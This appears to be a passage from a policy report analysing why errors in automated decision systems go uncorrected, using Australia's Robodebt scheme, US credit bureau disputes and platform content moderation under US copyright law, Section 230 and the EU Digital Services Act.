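Elizabeth Bundy, who managed the appeals branch, gave the Commission a more ordinary explanation. According to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling*, she testified that she had never read Carney's decision, because a branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. She had not read the 2014 advice either. She said it had been an extremely busy time and she had assumed that others had resolved the legal questions. She also conceded that the department had relied on a "flawed assumption" (The New Daily, 2023).

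Thirteen thousand decisions a year among 400 people is about 33 each. The staff had other work, but they did not all need to read every decision, since one person could have picked out those that rejected averaging. Some of the department's lawyers had read those rulings. The law required the secretary of DSS, the department's most senior official, to have due regard to relevant tribunal decisions, but nobody told the secretary about them.

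The Commission found that neither department had a system for reviewing tribunal decisions and raising the important ones with senior officials, as the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) notes. Poor organisation could therefore explain why nothing came of the early rulings, but not the May 2018 recommendation, because the person who wrote it understood how an appeal might affect the scheme.

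### What finally stopped it

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | DSS lawyers question averaging | The Cabinet proposal leaves averaging out |
| 2015 | Only about 40% of people in the pilots make contact | DHS begins the full online rollout in September 2016 without a proper evaluation |
| December 2016 to January 2017 | The press reports wrong debts and a suicide; a welfare council writes to the minister | Ministers attack the critics in the media |
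| March 2017 | Carney rules that averaging cannot prove a debt | DHS does not appeal and keeps averaging |
| August 2018 | The law firm Clayton Utz advises in draft that averaging is not permissible | Neither department acts on the draft, and the firm never finalises it |
| March 2019 | Government solicitors give similar advice after a recipient named Masterton sues | DHS sets out to recalculate her debt as zero, hoping to end the case, and seeks further advice |
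| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, says that averaged data alone cannot prove a debt | The government settles a second case, Amato, and accepts a court declaration against averaging |

On 19 November 2019, shortly before the Amato settlement became formal, the government announced that it would no longer raise debts based solely on averaging. That was 32 months after Carney's ruling. According to a footnote in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023), there were 220,439 reviews before 2017 and 928,751 afterwards, so about four-fifths came after the press had exposed the problem.

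The two court cases forced the change because DHS could not dispose of them as it had the tribunal rulings. The Federal Court could decide in public whether averaging was lawful. DHS tried to avoid a ruling in Masterton's case by removing her debt, but Amato's case followed, and by then the Solicitor-General's advice had left the government with little to argue.

Money seems to have mattered less at this stage, since the budget alone gave the department good reason to reconsider the scheme. Robodebt had been a financial disappointment well before 2019, partly because DHS had overestimated the number and size of the debts, and partly because the online system worked so badly that the department had to hire many temporary staff. In September 2019 the government said that it had spent A$606 million and recovered A$785 million.

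Politics better explains why the scheme lasted so long. Morrison had said he planned to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat", and the Commission described public servants going to great lengths to please ministers who wanted savings. Abandoning averaging would also have exposed the government to refund claims from everyone who had already paid, and that became harder to face as the number of debts grew. HMRC, by contrast, could restore a payroll check without conceding that its whole scheme was unlawful.

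### The bill, and who felt it

In May 2020 the Solicitor-General advised that the government was bound to lose part of a class action that recipients had begun on the day averaging ended. The government then announced that it would refund debts based on averaging that people had paid and cancel those they had not. It repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and, according to the Commission, wrote off a total of A$1.751 billion in debts. It settled the class action in November 2020, on the day the trial was due to start, and valued the settlement at A$1.2 billion. The package that the Federal Court approved in June 2021 came to about A$1.87 billion, including refunds and cancelled debts.

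AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reported that about 125,000 people were due compensation under a further settlement. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reported in June 2026 that the scheme had cost the government more than A$2.4 billion. In September, Parliament passed a law to facilitate the compensation payments, according to OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026).

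A bill of A$2.4 billion is more than the whole 2015 package was expected to save, but much of it is probably money the government was never entitled to. When the government refunds a false debt of A$2,860, it gives up its gain from the error, which raises s from below zero to about zero. It bears part of the harm only if it also compensates the person for months of worry and hours spent looking for payslips.

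The officials who designed the scheme probably felt little of this cost. They promised savings in 2015, and the payments came out of the general budget between five and eleven years later. By the time of the first settlement, DHS no longer existed as a department. Even an official who foresaw the lawsuits in 2015 could reasonably have expected someone else to be in charge when they arrived. A cost this distant will influence officials' decisions only if the finance ministry or Parliament brings it forward, for example by charging the department's budget for each debt that a tribunal overturns.

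A large future liability can even make correction less likely. When a deployer has to pay only if its errors are exposed, it can reduce the expected bill by checking more carefully or by keeping quiet. The person who wrote the May 2018 recommendation saw the danger that the rulings posed and proposed keeping them out of public view, which was easy because the tribunal's decisions were unpublished.

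Personal consequences were slow as well. The Commission put its referrals of individuals for further investigation in a sealed chapter, which was released almost three years later. The socialist news site WSWS (2026) reported that the chapter named five public servants and Morrison. The Commission had referred Morrison to the National Anti-Corruption Commission for not making "obvious" inquiries in 2015. That body concluded that he had relied on his department's advice. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) also recommended changing the law so that the public service commissioner could investigate former agency heads and declare former officials in breach of their duties. Without such a power, an official might escape discipline by leaving.

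### Publishing the rulings and passing them upwards

The Commission made five recommendations about tribunal decisions:

- Services Australia, the successor to DHS, should identify first-tier cases that raise significant legal or policy issues and bring them to senior officials.
- It should train its lawyers on when to recommend appeals and on their duty to heed tribunal rulings.
- DSS should make sure that significant decisions reach its secretary.
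- The tribunal's replacement should publish first-tier social security decisions that involve significant conclusions of law or affect policy.
- The government should revive the Administrative Review Council, which used to monitor how agencies make decisions and had lost its funding in the same 2015 budget that launched Robodebt.

The government accepted every recommendation, fully or in principle, and has carried out the last two. The Administrative Review Tribunal replaced the Administrative Appeals Tribunal on 14 October 2024, and the law now requires it to publish any decision its president considers legally or administratively significant. The same law re-established the Administrative Review Council.

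The law also went beyond the Commission's proposals. The new tribunal's president must notify ministers and agencies of "systemic issues", meaning problems that recur across its cases. A senior panel can decide important questions and publish guidance that other members must consider. The tribunal can also order a department to attend a first-tier hearing, a power its predecessor lacked when DHS declined Carney's invitation.

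Emilios Kyrou, the judge who heads the new tribunal, argued before the law passed that with these powers the tribunal would have taken steps against Robodebt by March 2017. Parliament then weakened one of the powers for benefit cases. The Administrative Review Council's *Social security inquiry*, an issues paper of August 2025, explains that neither side in such a case can ask for the senior panel, so the president has to notice the issue and refer it himself. Under the law, the department also does not take part at the first tier unless it asks to or the tribunal orders it to, and a department that does not take part has a narrower duty to assist the tribunal. The Commission had criticised DHS for failing to mention Carney's ruling in later cases, and the narrower duty may make such omissions easier to defend.

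The two departments have made slower progress on passing rulings upwards. The Ombudsman's December 2024 report examined four agencies, including Services Australia, and found that only the workers' compensation and disability agencies had an agency-wide approach to learning from tribunal cases. Services Australia relied on established practices that it had not always formalised.

An early test involved income apportionment, another way of spreading earnings across fortnights, which Services Australia had used until December 2020. The share of first-tier benefit decisions that the old tribunal changed rose from 26% in 2022-23 to 49% in 2023-24, when it made a number of decisions about apportionment. In August 2024, the old tribunal's ruling in one case cast doubt on how DSS was recalculating the affected debts. On 23 October, nine days after the new tribunal opened, DSS announced that it would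 follow its own interpretation of the law instead.

This time the disagreement was public. In December 2024 the president of the Administrative Review Tribunal issued his first notice of a systemic issue. The tribunal's *President issues first notice of systemic issue* (2024) lists the minister, the secretary of DSS, the Attorney-General and the Council among the notice's recipients. Kyrou (2024), in *Notice of Systemic Issue No 1 of 2024*, framed the question as whether an agency should apply the tribunal's reading of a law in later cases or keep to its own. DHS had faced the same choice after Carney's ruling. A notice ensures that the secretary knows of such a ruling, but it does not compel the agency to follow it.

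A second notice, the Administrative Review Tribunal's *Notice of Systemic Issue No 1 of 2025* (2025), has led to more action. It concerns tax refunds that the government automatically takes to repay family benefit debts. The tax office (ATO) did not tell people in its notices how to challenge this, and both agencies involved argued that the tribunal had no decision to review. The ATO responded that it had been working on the problem since May 2024. By July 2026 the government had introduced a bill to address parts of the problem, according to the Administrative Review Council's *Meeting of ARC 29 July 2026* (2026). The Council's report on how the tribunal handles benefit cases had been due by 30 June, but members were still discussing how to finish it at that meeting.

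## Credit reports and credit scores in the United States

An American who finds someone else's debt on her credit report has to persuade companies that she never chose and that earn their money from lenders, whereas people with a Robodebt demand could dispute it with the department that had calculated it. Rebecca Sheppard, an accountant in Colorado, spent nearly a year trying to remove her ex-husband's $240,000 student loan from her report. ProPublica reported in March 2026 that her credit score had fallen by roughly 85 points and that she no longer expected to qualify for a mortgage on a more accessible home for herself and her disabled father.

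### From a lender's records to a refused loan

Nearly 15,000 lenders, debt collectors and other *furnishers* send records of people's accounts to three large credit bureaus: Equifax, Experian and TransUnion. Each bureau keeps files on more than 200 million people, according to the *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2022) from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator. A formula turns each file into a credit score, which ranks people by how likely they are to repay. Lenders, landlords and some employers buy the reports and scores.

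A lender that refuses an applicant because of her credit score is the deployer of that score. The credit bureaus are also deployers, because they use automated systems to decide whose file a debt belongs in and to process disputes from people who say the debt isn't theirs.

Consumers cannot opt out of the credit reporting system or take their business elsewhere. The National Consumer Law Center (2026), an advocacy group, quotes a 2017 CFPB finding that the credit bureaus "lack incentives and under-invest in accuracy". Lenders want accurate data, but some errors cost them more than others. A lender may approve a loan that then defaults if a bureau leaves a real debt out of a file, but when a bureau adds a stranger's debt, most of the harm falls on the person in the file.

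That difference may affect how the bureaus match records to people. The bureaus accept a match on seven of the nine digits of a Social Security number, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *What States Can Do to Stop Credit Reporting Abuses*. A loose rule picks up debts recorded with a typing error, but it also mixes up people with similar names and numbers.

### What happens to a dispute

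The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 requires bureaus to follow reasonable procedures to make their reports as accurate as possible. When someone disputes an entry, the bureau must reinvestigate and remove anything it finds to be wrong or cannot verify. It may reject a frivolous dispute, but it must tell the person.

Suppose a woman writes to a credit bureau to say that a loan on her report belongs to her former husband, and encloses a letter that proves it. The bureau picks a code for the type of dispute and sends it to the lender through e-OSCAR, an online system that the three bureaus share. The bureau can also include a short note and, since 2013, her documents. The lender looks up the account and replies that the entry is correct or needs changing, and the bureau updates its file to match.

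This procedure works well if the error arose on the way from the lender to the bureau. But if the lender's own record is wrong, comparing the entry with it only confirms the mistake. The chance of catching an error, m in the checking condition s × p × m × H > k, is then close to zero unless somebody reads the documents. The National Consumer Law Center says that bureaus do little more than forward a two- or three-digit code and accept whatever answer they receive.

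Sheppard disputed the loan twice with the bureaus and then, in June 2025, complained through the CFPB. All three bureaus replied that they had verified the debt, and none addressed her documents. In December she sent another dispute by certified mail, with a letter from the loan's account manager saying that she was not responsible. TransUnion replied with a postcard saying it did not believe the dispute came from her. TransUnion told ProPublica that it cannot change information without sufficient documentation and clear instructions from the consumer.

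TransUnion had 171 people handling disputes over 38 million items in 2021. That is about 220,000 items per person, or one every half-minute of an ordinary working year, so software must have handled most of them. The company has since added staff but would not say how many.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act lets consumers sue a credit bureau that violates it. If the violation was careless, the bureau owes the consumer her actual losses and legal fees. If it was wilful, a court can award $100 to $1,000 without proof of loss, plus punitive damages. This standard is closer to negligence than to strict liability.

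Furnishers, such as lenders, have more protection. A consumer cannot sue a lender just for sending false information to a bureau, because the Act leaves enforcement of that rule to public authorities. She can sue only if a bureau passed on her dispute and the lender then failed to investigate it properly. Someone who complains only to the lender therefore cannot sue under this part of the Act, even though the lender made the mistake and is best placed to correct it.

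Federal courts have narrowed these rights further by excusing bureaus and furnishers from resolving "legal" disputes. This exemption is partly reasonable, because a clerk at a credit bureau cannot hold a trial over who signed a contract. But courts have also applied it to identity theft. In a Florida case that the National Consumer Law Center describes, a victim lost her claim over the debt on her report even though the thief had pleaded guilty. The group argues that the Act already resolves such cases, because it requires bureaus to delete information they cannot verify.

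### How many reports are wrong

The best-known measurement of errors in credit reports comes from a study that the Federal Trade Commission published in 2012. About 1,000 randomly chosen consumers went through their reports with trained helpers and disputed whatever looked wrong. One in five had an error that a bureau then corrected, and one in 20 had an error serious enough to get them refused credit or charged more for it. If that last rate still held, about 10 million people would have such an error today.

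The study relied on the dispute system to define an error. If a bureau rejected a valid dispute, the study did not count the error, which made its figures too low. But a bureau might also have deleted a correct entry because the lender failed to reply, and the study would have counted that as an error.

Surveys that the magazine publisher Consumer Reports ran in 2021 and 2024 found similar percentages, according to the National Consumer Law Center. The surveys are weaker evidence because they relied on volunteers who checked their own credit reports. People who suspect a problem are more likely to volunteer, and volunteers can mistake an unfamiliar company name for an error.

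All these figures concern errors in the data. Such errors also include missing entries. Kwami Abdul-Bey, an Air Force veteran in Arkansas, told ProPublica that ten years of mortgage payments had vanished from his file. Several lenders then refused to refinance his loans because his credit history was too short.

A score can also mislead when every entry behind it is correct. If a formula predicts that 12% of people with a certain history will default and only 6% do, the formula is wrong about that group. The right to dispute entries does not help them, because none of the entries are false. Even a perfectly calibrated score does not show which members of a group will default. If a lender refuses everyone with a 12% risk of default, about 88 of every 100 people it refuses would have repaid.

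### Why lenders learn from only one kind of error

A lender that earns $600 on each repaid loan and loses $6,000 on each default makes money as long as fewer than about 9% of borrowers default. Suppose its score overstates the risk of one group of 100 applicants and understates the risk of another group of 100.

| | Defaults the score predicts | Defaults if the lender lends | Lender's decision | Cost to the lender | What its accounts show |
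|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 6 | 12 | Approves | $19,200 lost | A loss |
| Second group | 12 | 6 | Refuses | $20,400 of profit forgone | Nothing |

The two mistakes cost the lender nearly the same amount, but it will find and fix only the first. Because the lender loses money on wrongful refusals too, cost-shifting alone cannot explain why it neglects them. It has no evidence that they happened. Wrongly refused applicants are also harmed, for example by being unable to buy a house, and that harm would not appear in the lender's accounts even if it knew about the mistake.

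A lender can get some of the missing evidence by approving a small random sample of the people it would normally refuse. This is expensive if the score was right. On 100 such loans to a group with a true default rate of 12%, the lender would lose $19,200. The lender can also buy later credit reports on people it refused, to see whether they repaid somebody else. This works only for people who found another lender, and it relies on the bureaus' data being correct.

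The same blind spot probably weakens the pressure on credit bureaus. A lender that turned Sheppard away because of her ex-husband's loan would lose a customer without knowing that the report was wrong, so it would have no reason to complain to the bureau. If a bureau instead omits a real debt and the borrower defaults, the lender loses money and has reason to ask what went wrong.

### What happened when the regulator pressed

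The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) runs a complaint system that gives consumers some of the leverage they lack because they are not the credit bureaus' customers. The CFPB forwards each complaint to the company, which has up to 60 days to answer and must assign its answer to a category. In credit reporting, an answer categorized as "relief" usually means that the credit bureau changed the person's report. The change does not prove that the old entry was wrong, because deleting a disputed entry may be cheaper than investigating it.

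In 2019 the three bureaus reported relief in nearly 25% of complaints. By 2021 the rate was below 2%, according to the CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2023). Complaints had risen sharply, and all three bureaus had begun refusing to answer those they suspected a third party had written. Equifax and TransUnion also sent many complaints to their own dispute departments without telling the CFPB the result. From 2019 to 2021 Equifax, citing automation, cut the staff handling complaints and disputes from 1,300 to 1,040, and TransUnion cut its own from 255 to 171. Experian increased its dispute agents from 550 to 730.

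The CFPB published a critical report in January 2022, and a House subcommittee questioned the bureaus that year. The bureaus then relaxed their filters. To make a fair comparison, the CFPB looked only at complaints that had received an individual answer from employees who had answered complaints both before and after the change. The share of these complaints that led to relief rose from 14% to 56%.

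Complaints that got through the filters succeeded far less often than complaints did later. They should have succeeded more often if the filters had been removing mainly worthless complaints. Staff turnover cannot explain the rise in the success rate. Over-trust in machines is not a good explanation either, because management chose the filters and relaxed them under outside pressure. However, the companies may also have told employees to be more generous, so some of the increase may not come from corrected errors.

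The CFPB also examined complaints from July 2022 that consumers had sent to all three bureaus on the same day, with the same description and attachments.

| | Equifax | Experian | TransUnion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints | 8,693 | 8,454 | 8,685 |
| Bureau reported relief | 53 (0.6%) | 2,441 (29%) | 3,876 (45%) |
| Written answer suggested a change to the report | 4,415 (51%) | 2,327 (28%) | 3,614 (42%) |

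Equifax changed reports about as often as TransUnion but recorded almost none of the changes as relief. Any comparison of the bureaus' published relief rates has to account for such differences in recording. The gap between Experian and the others is harder to explain, though some disputed entries may not have been in all three files.

### What happened when enforcement weakened

In February 2025 Russell Vought, a White House official, became acting director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) and ordered it to stop nearly all its work. The bureau later dropped enforcement actions and tried to dismiss most of its staff. Negotiations with TransUnion to settle claims over its dispute handling also ended.

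ProPublica analyzed the complaint data and found that Experian gave relief in nearly 20% of complaints in 2024 but less than 1% in 2025. TransUnion's rate had been fairly steady for years, but it began to fall sharply in the summer of 2025 and by October was about half its previous level. Equifax showed no similar decline. Days before the change of administration, it had agreed to pay $15 million and reform its dispute process under a binding multiyear order.

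This pattern is what one would expect if outside pressure had been keeping the bureaus' correction rates up. The $15 million payment was probably the smaller part of the pressure on Equifax. Spread over as many disputed items as TransUnion handled in 2021, it comes to about 40 cents an item, which would not pay for much investigation. A legal duty to reform that a regulator or court can enforce is harder to treat as a business expense.

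One of several other possible explanations is that a larger share of complaints were baseless. Complaints about credit reporting rose from 2.7 million in 2024 to 5.8 million in 2025. If all the additional complaints were baseless, relief rates would fall by about half even if the bureaus treated every genuine complaint as before. That could account for TransUnion's decline, but Experian's would require about a twentyfold increase in complaints. Equifax had a similar increase in complaints without a similar decline in its relief rate.

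Relief rates may also differ between companies because they handle and record complaints differently. TransUnion says that it now redirects poorly documented third-party complaints to an internal channel, where consumers might still get corrections that outsiders can't count. The law firm Cooley's *CFPB Reboots Customer Complaint System* notes that companies have also defined relief differently. Across all companies, 40% of credit reporting complaints in 2025 ended in non-monetary relief, according to the CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026), but this overall figure hides the differences between companies.

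The timing of the CFPB's retreat fits TransUnion's decline better than Experian's, which may well have begun earlier. In 2022 Experian reported relief in nearly half of the complaints from people who said they had already disputed the entry, though ProPublica's 2024 figure covers a wider set of complaints, so the two are not strictly comparable. Experian also still faces a CFPB lawsuit over its dispute handling, which should have made it more cautious. The company denies the allegations and says it investigates all legitimate complaints.

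Weaker enforcement probably reduced relief, but the evidence cannot show by how much. With only three companies to compare, one of them under a special order, much of the difference could be due to something particular to Experian.

### The case against mass-produced disputes

The credit bureaus argue that many complaints come from *credit repair* firms, which charge people to challenge negative entries even when the entries are true. In a study that the bureaus commissioned, nearly half of the complaints appeared to share wording with other complaints. As many as 46,000 businesses offer credit repair, and most are one-person businesses. Federal regulators have sued several for charging illegal fees.

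These firms also create an externality. Sending a thousand template letters costs almost nothing, especially with AI to vary the wording, but the bureaus have to deal with each one. If a bureau deletes a true record of default to save trouble, the next lender may misjudge the risk. The letters also harm people with genuine errors, whose disputes wait in the same queue. National Mortgage News' *Experts weigh whether CFPB database tweaks help or hurt* reports the industry complaint that real disputes are "getting lost in the shuffle".

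Mass disputes also reduce the value of checking. Suppose that 40% of disputes are valid, and then baseless ones double the total. Only 20% are now valid, so the average investigation corrects half as many errors for the same money. Even a bureau that bore the full cost of its errors would want some way to filter disputes.

The filters also make errors, and consumers bear the consequences. The bureaus' earlier filters blocked complaints that used sample letters published by the CFPB and the Federal Trade Commission. Shared wording is weak evidence of fraud when consumers may have copied it from a government letter. The law also allows a relative or other representative to complain on someone's behalf. In 2025 companies returned about 469,800 complaints of all kinds as suspected fraud, and a single bureau, which the CFPB did not name, returned more than 90% of them. Either that bureau received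 most of the fraudulent complaints or it was much quicker to suspect fraud.

### The CFPB's changes in 2026

Total complaints to the CFPB rose from 3.2 million in 2024 to 6.6 million in 2025. On 27 January 2026, the credit bureaus' trade association asked the CFPB to tighten access to its complaint system. According to the Consumer Federation of America, on 4 February the CFPB added warnings, which anyone complaining about any financial product must click through. JD Supra's *CFPB Adds Disclosures to Consumer Complaint Portal* explains that consumers must now attest that they have already disputed the problem with the credit bureau.

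The CFPB says complaints had become a way around the Fair Credit Reporting Act's dispute process. Advocates reply that the law creating the CFPB lets people choose where to complain first. In 88% of credit reporting complaints in 2025, the consumer reported having already gone to the company.

Companies' records are a poor way to check consumers' statements that they had already disputed an error. According to the CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025), about 90% of consumers complaining about errors said they had disputed them before, but from 2024 to mid-2025 Equifax confirmed this in only about 37% of cases and TransUnion in about 30%. Experian usually reported earlier disputes in a larger share of cases than consumers did. People often complain to all three bureaus, so differences this large probably come more from the bureaus' records than from differences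 in who complained.

On 24 June the CFPB announced further changes, citing abuse of the system. Orrick's *CFPB announces changes to address ‘flaws’ in consumer complaint system* (2026) lists two-factor authentication, planned address checks and a new manual that standardises how companies classify their responses. Authentication is a better way to stop bots than guessing from a letter's wording, because a real person can pass the test. The manual may finally make the bureaus' relief rates comparable with each other, but it will make them harder to compare with earlier years. In May, WTOP's *Should You Even Bother Making a Complaint to the CFPB* (2026) reported that the CFPB had proposed cutting the team that handles complaints to 40% below its size at the start of 2025.

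On 14 August the CFPB said it would stop publishing complaint narratives, which consumers write in their own words, because they were unverified and gave only one side. *The CFPB Addresses Database Flaw* (2026), from the lenders' trade group AFSA, points out that people can still complain and companies must still respond. But outsiders lose a source of early warnings. ProPublica's *Dispatches* (2026) reports that narratives had helped reporters find a lending operation in Wisconsin that charged rates of about 600% a year.

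The announcement covered narratives and charts, so outsiders may still be able to calculate how often each bureau grants relief. State attorneys general can also enforce the federal Act, and more than 30 of them won a settlement from the three bureaus in 2015. Sheppard sued all three bureaus in January 2026 without waiting for federal or state regulators.

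## Automated removal of online content

A lender that refuses a good borrower loses the profit on the loan, even if it never finds out. A social media platform can lose very little from its mistakes, because removing a lawful post harms the person who wrote it and leaving up a threat or a scam harms the people who see it. The law determines which of these errors the platform is liable for.

Platforms usually have software score each post for the chance that it breaks the law or the platform's rules, and they act on posts that score above a threshold. Write q for that chance, a for what it costs the platform to remove an acceptable post, and b for what it costs the platform to leave up a harmful one. Removal costs the platform (1 − q) × a on average, and leaving the post up costs q × b. Removal is therefore the cheaper choice when

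q > a / (a + b)

Suppose that leaving up a harmful post and removing a harmless one each do $200 of harm. A platform that bore all of that harm would remove any post that was more likely than not to be harmful. If it bore the full $200 for a harmful post but only $2 for a wrongful removal, it would remove any post with more than about a 1% chance of being harmful, including posts that were 98% likely to be fine. It would also have little reason to pay for human review, since preventing a wrongful removal would save it only $2. Penalties in welfare can be unequal too, as with the food stamp error charges on US states.

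### Copyright notices in the United States

American copyright law gives platforms a threshold close to that 1%. A company can owe damages when its users upload films or songs without permission, but section 512 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 protects companies that follow set steps. *The Rise of Robo Notice* (Karaganis and Urban, 2015) describes this safe harbour as part of a process that Congress meant to be cheaper and faster than a lawsuit. Some AI liability proposals would offer deployers a similar safe harbour.

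The process starts when a copyright owner sends a notice that identifies the work and the page. The platform promptly removes the material and tells the uploader. If she thinks the removal was a mistake, she can send a counter-notice saying so under penalty of perjury and agreeing that the owner may sue her in federal court. The platform restores the material 10 to 14 business days later unless the owner sues.

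A platform that follows the notice-and-takedown procedure in US copyright law is not liable to the uploader for a removal made in good faith. If it ignores a valid notice, it risks losing its protection from copyright liability. The sender of a false notice is liable only for knowingly misrepresenting the facts. In *Lenz v. Universal Music* (2015), a federal appeals court ruled that copyright owners must consider whether the law permits a use before they demand its removal, but that a sincere belief that it does not is enough. When a company's software sends millions of notices that nobody reads, an uploader harmed by a false one will struggle to prove that the company knew it was false.

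The best-known measurement of doubtful notices is more than a decade old. *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2017) found mistakes by both people and automated senders. Its data came mainly from six months of 2013, when Google received more than 108 million removal requests in 288,675 notices, or about 375 requests per notice. Nearly all the requests concerned its web search. *Takedown in two worlds* (Urban, Schofield and Karaganis, 2017) examined a random sample of 1,827 of the requests. According to TorrentFreak's *28% of Piracy Takedown Requests Are "Questionable"*, 28.4% raised clear questions about their validity. In 4.2%, the reported page did not list the work named in the request. Applied to all the requests, those rates come to about 31 million questionable requests and 4.5 million mismatches.

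A questionable request may still be valid. According to a critique on Nova Southeastern University's copyright website, the researchers never fully analyzed fair use, the rule that permits some copying without permission. The objection is reasonable, and it makes the 4.2% firmer evidence than the 28.4%. The critique also cites Google's compliance with 97% of notices, but this is weak evidence that the requests were valid, because a company that risks liability by refusing has good reason to grant doubtful requests. If both figures described the same requests, at least a quarter of all requests were questionable and succeeded anyway.

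More recent figures come mostly from YouTube, which Google owns. Its Content ID system, a private arrangement that goes beyond section 512, compares uploads with files supplied by copyright owners and claims any matching video for the owner. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024* reports that in over 90% of cases, copyright owners chose to take the advertising revenue instead of blocking the video. Uploaders disputed 0.54% of automated claims and 1.13% of manual ones, and over 65% of disputes ended in their favour.

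Uploaders typically won disputes because the claimant released the claim or did not answer in time. Claimants have 30 days to answer, according to YouTube's *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools*. Even if uploaders had disputed all types of claims at the lower rate for automated claims, they would have filed about 12 million disputes and won nearly 8 million in the year. The 99% of claims that went undisputed may be mostly correct, but uploaders may also let a claim stand because only a few dollars of advertising revenue are at stake, or because they worry that losing a dispute could lose them their channel.

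Copyright owners become much choosier when they have to pay to continue. If an uploader keeps disputing a claim, YouTube eventually restores the video, and the owner has to go to court to pursue the claim. In 2025, 10,698 claims reached this stage, and fewer than 1% of them led to a lawsuit. Some of the rest were probably sound but too small to justify the cost of a lawyer.

False notices also seem to be more common where the sender has little to lose. In 2025 YouTube's reviewers judged more than 6% of the requests sent through its public web form to be likely false claims of ownership. Google's *Transparency Report* cites the example of a creator trying to remove a competitor's video. Google reported that the rate of attempted abuse in late 2023 was ten times as high on the form as in its limited-access tools. YouTube vets the users of those tools, which explains some of the difference,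 but these users also risk losing access to the tools if they misuse them.

### When the platform pays for neither error

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 covers most other American claims about users' posts. It bars courts from treating a platform as the publisher of what its users write, so the platform is rarely liable for leaving a post up. It also protects good-faith decisions to remove objectionable material. Copyright and federal crimes are among the exceptions. With a and b both close to zero, the platform has no legal reason to prefer one error to the other or to spend money avoiding either. Any incentive to do so has to come from users, advertisers or politicians.

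Twitter's record on hate speech suggests that platforms can leave errors uncorrected when few outsiders make those errors expensive. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood et al., 2026) examined 540,000 tweets in eight languages, sampled from all 375 million posted on one day in September 2022 and labelled by native speakers. Five months later, 80% of the hateful tweets were still online, although Twitter's policy prohibited them. After adjustment for other features of the tweets and their authors, scams were 29 percentage points more likely than neutral tweets to have disappeared, and adult content was 17 points more likely. For hate speech, violent or not, the difference was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

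Users had deleted some of the missing tweets themselves, so Twitter removed less than 20%. Section 230 cannot explain this by itself, since most hate speech is legal in the United States and Twitter would not have been liable for it even without that law. Scams may also be easier for software to recognise than hate speech. But Twitter could have done much better with existing technology. Although software could not reliably decide which tweets were hateful, it ranked them well enough for human reviewers to start with the worst. In a simulation, the number of moderators that Twitter later reported would have prevented about a quarter of exposure to hate. Preventing 80% of exposure to hate in English would have cost about 1.3% of Twitter's annual revenue.

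Germany's Network Enforcement Act allowed fines of up to €50 million for platforms that systematically failed to remove illegal posts. Yet Twitter removed German-language hate speech no more often than hate speech in languages without such a law. Tonneau and colleagues estimate that preventing 80% of exposure to it would have cost about $21 million a year, and argue that the maximum fines were already high enough to make moderation the rational choice.

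Whether spending $21 million makes financial sense depends on how likely the platform thinks a fine is. At 2022 exchange rates, it would have made sense only if it removed a 40% annual chance of the maximum fine. The German fines the researchers cite were much smaller: €2 million for Facebook and about €5 million for Telegram. Both were for reporting or procedural failures, not for failing to remove posts.

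### Appeals under the EU's Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) relies mainly on procedures to correct moderation errors. When a platform restricts a post or an account, it must send the user a statement of reasons. According to *Record Sufficiency* (2026), the statement must give the facts, the rule and why the post breaks it, any use of automation, and the ways to seek redress. The user can then complain to the platform free of charge, and the platform may not leave the decision to software alone.

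If that fails, she can go to an outside dispute body that a national regulator has certified. She pays nothing or a nominal fee. The platform pays the body's fees even if it wins, unless she acted in obvious bad faith. The DSA also lets people use both routes if they reported a post that the platform left up. Platforms send their statements of reasons, without personal data, to a public database.

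According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users challenged 165 million decisions through platforms' internal appeals in two years, and platforms reversed 30% of them. In *DSA appeals*, Maynard uses the largest platforms' reports to calculate a reversal rate of 39.1% for the second half of 2025. This rate excludes Google Search, which logged 17.8 million complaints but did not disclose the outcomes.

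These rates cover only appealed decisions, so platforms may get far fewer than a third of all their decisions wrong. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put the share of wrongful removals on Facebook and Instagram worldwide at about one in ten. If 100 of 1,000 removals are wrong, and 20% of the wronged users and 5% of the others appeal, there will be 65 appeals. A perfect reviewer will reverse 20 of them, or 31%, and 80 wrongful removals will stand. If the platform makes the appeal form so hard to find that half as many people in each group appeal, the reversal rate will still be 31%, but 90 wrongful removals will stand.

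The number of reversals is more informative than the rate. In two years, platforms reversed almost 50 million decisions that they judged to be wrong, and this figure excludes errors that nobody appealed.

The public database cannot supply the missing number, because it records what platforms did and why, but not which decisions were wrong, and it has no entries for posts that platforms left alone. Even its record of removals is unreliable. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares eight platforms' own transparency reports with 630 million statements of reasons that they submitted to the database for the second half of 2025. YouTube reported nearly 30 million actions that it took against user content on its own initiative under its rules, but the database contained only 170,000. X (formerly Twitter) reported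 20.9 million and submitted none to the database.

The transparency reports include estimates of both kinds of error. Facebook reported a precision of 96% for its automated moderation, meaning that 96% of the posts it flagged did break the rules, and a recall of 52%, meaning that it caught about half of the posts that broke the rules. It missed violations far more often than it flagged posts that broke no rules. YouTube reported a recall of 99.96% for advertisements and 0.15% for users' videos and comments. This gap probably reflects different ways of measuring, and Trujillo and colleagues question whether the figures are comparable.

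### What outside rulings change

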